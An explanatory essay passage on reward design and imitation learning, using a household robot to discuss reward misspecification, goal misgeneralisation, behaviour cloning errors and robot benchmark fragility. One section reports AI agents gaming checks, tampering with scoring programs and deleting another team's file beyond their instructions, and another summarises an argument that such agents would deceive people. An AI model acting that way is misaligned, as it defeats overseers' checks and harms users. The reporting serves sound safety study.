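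Next they gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to train the best agent they could. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted, meaning that they had earlier tried and dropped a reward function that did much better with some standard algorithm. Among all 30 participants, 83% had a reward function whose best policy was the intended one when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

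Most participants scored each situation by how good it seemed and overlooked that the agent adds the scores up. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. The best policy for this reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever, receiving 0.3 per step. Another participant noted that this makes any positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty a mistake, yet submitted a function that gave 0.5 for it.

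The study used a single toy problem and gave participants only an hour. But they had a precise measure of success and only 12 layouts to consider, and the home-help robot's designers have neither advantage. Booth and colleagues take the drop between layouts as support for inverse reward design, since the written rewards were reliable only in some of the environments they were meant for.

More recent work tries to make shaping safe. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) requires any policy that is best under the new, more informative reward to be best under the original one too. This deals with sparse rewards without introducing new errors, provided that the original reward was right.

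### A correct reward and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that remain competent in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and earns its reward by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging the obstacles. In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

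The CoinRun reward function was correct throughout. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not favour one over the other. Alice's robot faces a similar ambiguity about lava, but with inverse reward design it keeps considering both possibilities instead of settling on one, as the CoinRun agent did.

Putting the coin in random places in just a few per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But the designers had to know which coincidence to break, and the company may not notice that all its test homes keep the toy box by the window. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to find such coincidences automatically. An agent's regret on a level is the gap between the best possible score and the score it gets. Training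 that maximises the average score can neglect rare levels where the two goals require different behaviour. An agent pursuing the wrong goal has high regret on those levels, so training that minimises the largest regret concentrates on them. They proved that this rules out goal misgeneralisation in an idealised setting. In grid worlds, practical versions were more robust than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The method also requires a training program that can generate a home with the box by the door.

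### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Even a designer who foresaw everything could be limited by what rewards can express. A Markov reward, like the transitions in a Markov decision process, does not depend on earlier steps. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that such a reward cannot always distinguish acceptable policies from unacceptable ones.

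The paper's smallest example has two states with two actions in each, which makes four policies. The designer accepts three of them and wants those three to be equally good and better than the fourth. Together, the three use both actions in each state. If all three are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state, so the fourth policy is optimal too. In this case, if the designer lets the three differ in value, a lower reward for the second action in each state ranks the unwanted policy last.

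With only two acceptable policies, even that can fail. Suppose the robot lays two places at a table, choosing a blue or a white plate for each, and the family wants the plates to match. The robot's state records only which place comes next. Let b₁ and w₁ be the rewards for a blue and a white plate at the first place, and b₂ and w₂ the rewards at the second. Leaving out the discount factor, which changes nothing here, the two matching tables earn

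(b₁ + b₂) + (w₁ + w₂)

in total, and the two mismatched tables earn

(b₁ + w₂) + (w₁ + b₂)

These sums are equal whatever numbers the designer picks, so the matching tables cannot both beat the mismatched ones. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives "always go in the same direction" as another such task.

The designer can easily fix the plate problem by recording the colour of the first plate in the state and giving a reward of 1 for a second plate that matches. Reward machines generalise this fix. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that they add just enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms work. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses an office example in which the agent receives rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three subtasks, but only if it does them in order. As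 with limescale in the kettle, the difficulty is deciding what the states should record, because designers who don't know the tasks don't know what the robot will need to remember. Abel and colleagues found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward or report that none exists, but these need the environment and the task as inputs.

Memory does not solve every case. According to Abel and Ho (2026) in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences if and only if they satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about timing. One of the standard axioms, continuity, implies that a small enough chance of disaster is worth taking for some ordinary benefit. A family violates this axiom if it would accept no risk to a child, however tiny, for any amount of tidying. Shakerinava,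 Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, characterise preferences like these, which need at least two numbers so that the agent can compare safety first and use tidiness only to break ties. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' drives are also hard to reduce to a single number, because hunger and thirst have lethal limits and work more like minimum requirements than quantities to maximise.

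It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Parents let children climb stairs despite the risk of a fall, so few families hold preferences that no finite penalty could approximate. For the home-help robot, setting the wrong reward values is probably a bigger danger than needing more than one number to express the reward.

### How often current agents exploit the measure of success

Many of today's agents are language models that write software or run other programs, and an automatic check often decides whether they have succeeded. An agent that passes the check without doing the job is reward hacking. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 8.0% and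 18.6% for two versions of Google's Gemini 4. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest in the group.

These figures cover more than one kind of failure. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent told to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using. This is closer to the varnished hallway than to the jigsaw, since the instruction did not cover other people's files. Gray Swan also counts tampering with the scoring program.

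Adding explicit rules does not reliably stop the behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it left the permitted scope of a test or did something the rules expressly prohibited. All five leading models in its cybersecurity tests cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants detectable loopholes in programming tasks to test whether a warning also deters exploits that the warning's author did not anticipate.

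Cheating can also carry over from one task to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. On a new problem, 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had not. Nobody retrained the models between problems, so the difference came from the information they had seen. Agents could therefore cheat more on a well-designed problem because of what they saw on an earlier one.

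The low cheating rates at the top of Gray Swan's list show that developers can make cheating rare on tasks with a definite check. Tidying a stranger's living room has no such check, so an evaluator would first have to decide what counts as cheating.

### Whether reward is enough

Some of the field's founders think a simple reward can achieve much more than these failures suggest. In *Reward Is Enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argued that maximising reward in a rich enough environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. It would have to recognise dirty utensils, handle them, remember where they go and perhaps persuade children to make less mess. The designers would not need to list these skills, since the robot would learn whatever helped. Silver and colleagues thought almost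 any reward might be enough, even one point for each round pebble an agent collects.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that each new skill needs its own reward, but it addresses the failures in this section less well because it concerns what an agent becomes able to do. The pebble collector could become extremely able without being any use to a family, and the kitchen robot might throw away a sourdough starter because it looks like mould. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and Abel and colleagues' proof from the same year. The two are consistent, since this paper is about the abilities that a reward can bring about and the proof is about the behaviour that a reward can single out.

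Critics have also objected to expressing reward as a single number. In *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) argued that agents should keep several objectives separate so that people can see and adjust the trade-offs. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes eliminating reward functions, partly because maximising reward makes an agent's plans hard to interpret. Mathewson makes the more practical objection that researchers could write rewards for Go and Dota because people had also built those environments, whereas nobody programs the real world. He expects rewards to keep coming from human judgement.

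Silver and Sutton accept much of that in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn mainly from measurable results in the world, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks. The user's stated goal would determine which measurements count, so someone who wants to get fitter might have an agent whose reward combines heart rate, sleep and steps walked. If the agent does something people dislike, their feedback changes the reward. In *"The Era of Experience" Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes replied that a capable agent trained this way would have reason to deceive people whenever deception earned more reward than honest work. Reward models, which learn from human ratings, have a similar problem.

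Silver and Sutton propose using feedback from users instead of writing one reward in advance for everything a household will want. Feedback arrives only after the robot has acted, so the proposal's success depends on whether users notice mistakes and can tolerate the consequences. If the robot breaks up a jigsaw, the family can rebuild it and tell the robot to leave the next one alone, but a mistake with the gas hob could cause serious harm before anyone corrects it.

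## How curated sets of examples fail on new tasks

The company could show the robot how to tidy instead of writing a reward for it. Suppose its engineers record six demonstrations. A wooden block, a toy car and a teddy bear go from the floor into the toy box, while a mug, a china plate and a glass go from the table to the kitchen counter. Several simple rules fit all six but give different results for other objects and places.

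| Rule that fits the demonstrations | Mug on the floor | Plastic plate on the table | Toy car on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toys go in the box, dishes go to the counter | Counter | Counter | Box |
| Things on the floor go in the box, things on the table go to the counter | Box | Counter | Counter |
| Breakable things go to the counter, everything else goes in the box | Counter | Box | Box |

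Suppose the robot records only whether an object is a toy or a dish, whether it is on the floor or the table, and whether it can break. That makes eight kinds of object, and the demonstrations cover two of them. Each of the other six kinds could go in the box or on the counter, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the demonstrations. For any kind the engineers left out, half of these rules put it in the box and half put it on the counter. A hundred more demonstrations with toys on the floor and china on the table would rule out none of them, but a single demonstration with a mug on the floor would leave only 32.

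The robot will still do something with the mug, and what it does depends on which rules its learning program favours. A program also trained on a lot of text about households may well favour the rule about dishes. In that case the text, rather than the six demonstrations, determines what the robot does.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A robot can also fail on the same task it was shown. Robots usually learn from demonstrations through behaviour cloning, which trains a program to predict the demonstrator's action from what the robot observes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that this ignores how the learner's actions affect what it observes next. If the robot grips a mug badly, the mug tilts. The demonstrators never held a tilted mug, so the robot has no example of what to do next and is likely to make another mistake.

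Let ε be the robot's error rate, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits, and let T be the number of steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the robot makes εT = 1 mistake on average if mistakes have no effect on later steps. If they do, Ross and Bagnell's bound on the expected number of mistakes is

T²ε = 100² × 0.01 = 100

The bound contains T² because it multiplies the chance that the robot ever leaves the demonstrator's path, which is at most Tε, by the number of steps it can then get wrong, which is at most T. How close a robot comes to the bound depends on when its mistakes happen and whether it can recover.

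| How mistakes behave | Expected wrong steps out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Each mistake affects only its own step | 1 |
| A second mistake cancels the first, a third undoes that, and so on | 29 |
| Mistakes are equally likely at every step, and the robot never recovers | 37 |
| The robot always gets the first step wrong and never recovers | 100 |

The figure of 29 comes from a formula by Kääriäinen that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) reproduce in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The last row is consistent with an error rate of 0.01 because one certain mistake in 100 steps is an average of 0.01 per step. The robot arms in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a report on a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, run at 20 to 50 steps a second, so 100 steps take only two to five seconds.

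Later theoretical results are better for programs that choose among separate options, such as words, and worse for robots. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a guarantee that doesn't worsen as the task gets longer, if training minimises the logarithmic loss, which is standard for language models. But *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint angles, errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless.

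Many robots now use action chunking, in which the program predicts several actions from one observation and carries them out before the next observation. According to *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the worst-case error over H steps can grow like 2^H without chunking and like (k+1)^(H/k) with chunks of k actions. For k = 8, the error grows by a factor of about 1.3 per step instead of 2, which is much slower but still exponential. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore also proposes changing how people collect the demonstrations.

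### Asking an expert about the robot's mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has the expert label the states that the robot itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the program learns a first policy from the recordings.
2. The robot tries the task with that policy, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each state it reached.
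3. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and learns a new policy from the whole set.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the designers keep the policy that does best in validation.

After a few rounds, the data include tilted mugs and what to do about them. Up to a constant, the bound on the extra cost falls from T²ε to uTε, where u is the maximum extra cost of one wrong action if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always recover within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound in the example falls from 100 to about 5. But no expert can recover from a smashed mug. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, asking an expert is no better than behaviour cloning, and *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) explains that DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable.

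DAgger helps an agent handle unfamiliar states, but it needs an expert for every unfamiliar task. Ross and colleagues tested it on a racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. Both experts already knew the task. The labels are the expert's actions for that task, so hours of corrections on tidying a kitchen don't teach a robot to descale a kettle in the same kitchen. Somebody who can descale kettles would have to watch the robot's attempts and supply the right movements, which is far more work than pressing a "good" or "bad" button.

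### Learning the wrong cause

An imitator can predict every demonstrated action correctly and still have learned the wrong reason for it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses as its main example two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, while the other has the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. This works on the recordings, but on the road the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian.

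De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which also giving policies the car's recent path made them drive worse in a realistic driving game. A test on held-out recordings would not have revealed the problem, because these policies predicted held-out demonstrations better than policies without the path. When driving, they went about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though with wide variation.

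Their remedy is to train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find which subset contains the true causes. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. The program can query an expert on the states where the candidate policies disagree most, which took far fewer queries than DAgger. It can also run the candidates and compare their rewards, but then someone has to write a reward function.

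Researchers have since found the same fault in many forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with imitators that repeat their previous action because, in most demonstrations, the next action resembles the last. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving programs that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and general robot models that tie their movements to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Each case has needed its own fix or expensive help from an expert, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works on another.

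### Reward models learned from ratings

People can often judge a result more easily than they can produce it, so the company might collect ratings instead of demonstrations. It could then train a reward model, a network that learns from the ratings to score new results, and use it as the reward function. Suppose people compare pairs of photographs of living rooms and usually prefer the one with clearer surfaces. A robot that searches hard for the highest score might empty every shelf into a cupboard, including the family's medicines. None of the photographs showed a room like that, so the reward model's high score for it is extrapolated from different rooms and may be wrong.

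Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people and its scores counted as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores. In the simpler of their two methods, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. As n grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. It closely followed

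R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the language model's original ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, optimisation would help up to d = 2 and have undone all its own good by d = 4. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results for n up to 60,000.

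Random errors in the scores don't easily explain the fall, because in the paper's simplest model of such errors, the gold score rises more slowly than the reward model's score but never declines. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation even in methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Win rates fit the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of ratings but found no explicit law for its effect, so a company can't use their study to work out how many ratings it would need.

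### Tests of robot models trained on demonstrations

Current robot models learn from far more than six demonstrations. Most of the models in recent tests are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Researchers often compare them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The best models succeed on these tasks more than 95% of the time, but the test scenes closely resemble the training scenes. Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* that the target object never moves in six of the ten tasks in one part of LIBERO.

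In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, changing seven aspects of the scenes one at a time. The success rate of Physical Intelligence's π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Another model, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with the camera moved and 37.2% with the new starting pose, but only to 92.4% with new backgrounds. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

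In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a model to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. It reached for a can of soup when one stood in the bottle's place, and closed its gripper on nothing when the researchers took the bottle away. It made nearly the same movement when the instruction was "xxx".

Both benchmarks had faults of their own. LIBERO-PRO's program gave models the old instruction while scoring them on the new task, as Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. Their corrected results cover π0.5, the successor to π0, and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7. The figures below are success rates averaged over LIBERO's four parts.

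| Change to the task | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 93% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 92% |
| Objects look different | 87% | 77% |
| Objects swap places | 27% | 1% |
| New goal | 26% | 20% |

The models do well when the movement they learned in training still works and badly when the task needs a different one. LIBERO-Plus had stray text, such as camera settings, in 85% of its instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed it, two small models improved by up to 52 percentage points, while the other eight changed by at most 8 points. The stray text therefore greatly affected a few comparisons but doesn't explain why the models are fragile in general.

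Fei and colleagues concluded that models tend to ignore instructions. Chen and colleagues offer a better explanation: the instruction selects a familiar movement, which the model then adjusts using the camera. They labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks. In 69% the arm did something from its training, often the original task, and in only 4% did it move incoherently. In nine attempts, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them. Each time, the arm accurately tracked the shifted position of the wrong object, which was now roughly where the target used to be. Similarly, the tidying robot chose by place when the engineers meant it to choose by kind.

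Scores have risen since the first of these tests. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus overall, but only 60.9% when the camera moves. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a model that scores 96.75% on standard LIBERO and 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without further training. In *RageVLA* (2026), a model trained on artificially varied scenes scores 65% across LIBERO-PRO's changes, compared with at most 25% for earlier models with results for the full set. The model does not seem to rely on memorised movements, because it usually failed when given wrong object positions, even in the original layouts.

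Models also differ widely. Ide and colleagues moved the target object by 4 to 12 cm, keeping only positions from which another model usually succeeded. With the standard positions, π0.5 and a model called X-VLA both scored about 98%. With the new ones, π0.5 scored 89.5% and X-VLA 22.1%.

### Whether broad enough data makes every task familiar

Many roboticists would reply that these failures come from narrow data. If the demonstrations cover enough homes, objects and chores, almost anything a family asks for will resemble something in them. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) supports this. It trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations covering more than 500 tasks. These models then needed fewer examples to learn a particular task than models trained on that task alone, and they performed better when conditions changed. *π0.5*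 (2025) tested its model only in settings absent from the training data, including three real homes.

The strongest evidence for breadth comes from Ai and colleagues, whose π0.7 learned from many robots, failed attempts and videos of people. It followed sequences of instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had never seen. In the training data, dishes always went into one bin and rubbish into another. When asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than earlier models, which tended to repeat the familiar pattern. It also folded shirts with a pair of arms that had no folding demonstrations in the training data, about as well as experienced human operators did on their first try with those arms. But Ai and colleagues say the amount of training data makes it hard to quantify how new a test instruction is. The same doubt applies to any success credited to breadth, since a task that looks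 new may have a close match in the data.

Controlled tests avoid that doubt by deliberately leaving some kinds of task out of training. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, trained models on 70 simulated tasks with a single arm. Their best model, π0.5, succeeded on 62.8% of the trained tasks, 46.7% of new combinations of familiar steps and 26.4% of tasks with new categories of object. When the arm completed any of the possible tasks in a new-category attempt, it was the requested one only 44% of the time, so the difficulty was often identifying the object rather than moving it. Adding ten demonstrations from each of 736 further tasks brought no consistent gain. This is evidence against the simplest form of the reply, though the extra tasks used the same verbs as the original 70, and the researchers didn't lengthen the training.

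Which features vary across demonstrations seems to matter more than how many demonstrations there are. Chen and colleagues trained a real robot arm on 400 demonstrations in one layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the 400 demonstrations were spread over four layouts, so that the same instruction called for different movements, and in 35 when training also paired matching demonstrations from different layouts. In simulation, using all the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them did not close the gap.

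The new demonstrations helped only with what they varied. In one part of LIBERO, every instruction is about a bowl. After training on varied layouts, the model handled new destinations better but still picked up the bowl when the instruction named another object. To fix that, the designers would have to know in advance that the object could change, much as the designers of the coin game had to know that the coin could move.

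A family could supply the missing examples itself, for instance by showing the robot how to lay Nana's table, but this also carries a risk. Ide and colleagues gave π0.5 extra training on three tasks it already knew, using scripted demonstrations, and on all three it got worse when the object started outside the standard positions. On one task it still succeeded every time from the standard positions, but its success rate from other positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Extra training on human demonstrations did much less harm, with an average drop of 6.6 points across ten tasks. A family would not notice either loss if it tested the robot only with the plates where they had been during the lesson.

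## Choosing one reward function for many possible environments

A company that can't write a good reward from scratch could search for one. It would give simulated robots many internal rewards, let them learn in a range of simulated homes, and keep the reward whose robots served their households best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) proposed this method in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* and extended it with Jonathan Sorg the following year. They found that the winning reward often encourages behavior the designer doesn't value in itself, such as opening an empty box.

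### A search over whole lifetimes

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function r* for a learning agent A in a way that amounts to

r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

- A is everything about the agent except its reward, including its learning algorithm, memory and settings.
- R is the set of reward functions that the search considers.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, and M is one environment drawn from it, such as a particular home.
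- h is the history of a whole lifetime in M with the reward r, including the agent's clumsy early attempts.
- F is the fitness function, which gives each history a single score. It stands for the designer's objective.
- E[F(h)] is the average score over the possible environments and over chance events within each one. "Arg max" picks the reward with the highest average.

Suppose F is the number of chores a robot completes in its first year. In 70% of homes, things are where the robot expects them, and in the other 30% they are not.

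| Internal reward | Orderly homes (70%) | Other homes (30%) | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed chores only | 900 | 100 | 660 |
| Completed chores, plus a little for opening unfamiliar cupboards | 850 | 600 | 775 |

The search selects the second reward, even though it does worse in most homes and opening cupboards doesn't count toward F. As long as R includes the reward that restates F, the selected reward's expected fitness is at least as high as that reward's.

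### Why water and boxes become rewarding

Singh and colleagues first tried the search in the food-and-water grid world, where a thirsty agent can't eat. Booth and colleagues later gave the same grid world to their volunteers. Fitness again counted only the steps without hunger, this time out of 75,000. The locations of the food and water changed between lifetimes but not within one. The search covered 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst.

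The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so a hungry agent gained 0.04 per step by not being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one also penalised thirst, and 0.04 was about the right penalty. Some reward functions made drinking so attractive that the agent ate too little.

Another experiment used two boxes in a grid of four rooms. A closed box held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step lifetime. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly better than doing nothing, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When the food arrived, the agent already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. An agent with the best food-only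 reward function still had to learn this, and afterwards mostly waited beside one box for it to close.

In both worlds, the best-performing reward reflects what is true in every environment. In one world the agent must drink in order to eat, and in the other it must open boxes to find food. The agent learns where the water or the boxes are. For the home-help robot, the reward might reflect that useful things are in cupboards, and the robot would learn which cupboard holds the colander.

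An agent rewarded only for eating would work all this out if it lived long enough. But its lifetime is short, and the food it misses while learning lowers F. Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged can also speed up learning, but Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards fades. A shaping reward for opening boxes would be useless if its influence had faded before the food appeared.

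### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues asked when it helps to give an agent a reward other than the designer's objective. They defined six agents, which the designer judges by the same objective.

| Internal reward | Settings the designer already uses | Best settings within the agent's limits | Best settings with no limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's objective | A | B | C |
| The best reward found by search | D | E | F |

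"Settings" here means everything else about the agent, such as how many steps ahead it plans. Moving right or down in the table gives the designer more to choose from, so performance can't get worse:

A ≤ B ≤ C ≤ F, A ≤ D ≤ E ≤ F and B ≤ E

The paper's main conjecture is that E is often strictly better than B, which would mean that limited agents benefit from a different reward. C and F should do equally well, because an agent with no limits can maximise the designer's objective directly. Finding B and E would require searching every feasible setting, so the experiments compared A with D.

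### Why a reward for food did worse than chance

The gap between A and D can be large, as it is for the simulated bird that searches three corridors for worms it can't see from a distance.

| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for food | 0.0000086 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 |
| Unbounded: keeps track of which corridor ends it has checked | 0.1153 |

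The bird rewarded only for food ate about 1/700 as much as a bird that moved at random. The food-rewarded bird learns a model of its world by counting what has followed each action. If it has stepped into the end of the top corridor ten times and found a worm once, it expects a worm there one time in ten. It also assumes an action it has never tried will have no effect.

Suppose the bird eats its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm appears in one of the other two corridors, but the bird's model predicts worms only in the top one, so the bird keeps going back there, where no worm can appear until it has eaten one somewhere else. With each failure, its estimate of the chance of finding a worm there falls, to one in twenty and then one in a hundred, but never reaches zero, and the model still predicts no worms in the corridors the bird hasn't explored. Singh and colleagues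 ran the same test over lifetimes of 10,000 steps. The food-only bird ate 1.1 worms on average, as one would expect if it usually got stuck after its first. A bird moving at random ate 61, because it had no false expectations to keep it in one corridor.

With the best internal reward the bird ate 409. This reward gives 0.147 for eating plus

0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. An action it took two steps ago earns about 0.49, while one it has neglected for fifty steps earns 0.97. The bird's model is as wrong as before, but it now earns more by trying neglected corridors than by returning to the top one.

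In a separate experiment, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The longest trip, from the end of one outer corridor to the end of the other, takes six moves. Eating takes a seventh step, and the reward counts on the eighth. A bird that planned fewer than eight steps ahead sometimes found no action that led to a reward within those steps, so it moved at random. Rewarding neglected actions made it search systematically, which in some cases helped as much as planning two steps further. A bird that planned eight steps ahead could reach every worm in its plans. The food-only reward then led to the best possible behaviour, so no other reward could improve on it.

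### Improving the reward or improving the agent

The unbounded bird did better than any bird with a specially designed reward, which suggests that designers should improve the agent when they can. For example, a household robot that remembers which drawers it has searched doesn't need a reward for trying new ones. Reward design is more attractive when the agent's limit is hard to remove. Sorg and colleagues tested a simulated two-link arm that had to swing its tip above a line. Changing the reward often helped more than changing how finely the agent represented the arm's position and speed.

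Some of these rewards also work in more than one environment. In one world, the bird's sensors could not tell apart two squares in a dark room. In another, a fan blew the bird away from the worm in a way its model couldn't represent. When rewarded only for food, the bird kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, or tried to push past the fan. The best rewards penalised going where the bird's predictions had been poor, so it took a longer way round. This was the more efficient route past the fan. A bird with a better model would probably have gone through the dark room, but the detour was better than getting stuck. With a single reward that used rounded numbers, the bird ate 0.0896 worms per step in the dark-room world and 0.0801 in the windy one, compared with 0.0138 and 0.0335 when rewarded only for food. Sorg and colleagues call this result small and preliminary, and the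 two worlds were very similar, but a penalty for unreliable predictions could plausibly be useful in many environments.

### The comparison with evolution

Singh and colleagues developed the framework partly to explain why animals explore and play. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Infants explore before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. On the evolutionary account, natural selection carried out the search, with reproductive success as F, and made exploration rewarding in itself because animals that explored left more descendants.

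The account treats both hunger and curiosity as rewards for behaviour that tended to lead to offspring, differing only in how directly it did so. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives an example from the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Many people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. People are poor at telling snakes apart and may not survive a mistake, so a general fear of snakes makes up for their limited knowledge.

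The comparison with evolution supports the idea that a search can find useful rewards, but a robot company can't search the way evolution did, by testing rewards in the real world over an enormous number of lifetimes and letting the failures die. Testing 54,000 rewards in 200 homes each would take 10.8 million robot lifetimes, so a company would have to simulate nearly all of them.

Better search methods reduce the number of lifetimes needed to find a good reward function. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that computed rewards for the food-and-water world. These programs did better than the best reward function from the original search, partly because that search could try only a fixed set of values. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the evolution only a little. Sorg instead developed an algorithm that adjusts the internal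 reward during the agent's own lifetime, so it doesn't need thousands of earlier lifetimes.

### Rewards learned across lifetimes

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, used a neural network as the reward function and trained it over many lifetimes:

1. The program draws a task from the distribution and starts an agent with a random policy.
2. The agent learns to maximise the network's output. The network's input is the history of the whole lifetime so far, including the rewards that the task itself has given.
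3. The program calculates how a small change to the network would have changed the agent's learning, and through it the task reward the agent earned later. It then adjusts the network to increase that reward.
4. A new lifetime begins with another task and another random policy, but with the same network.

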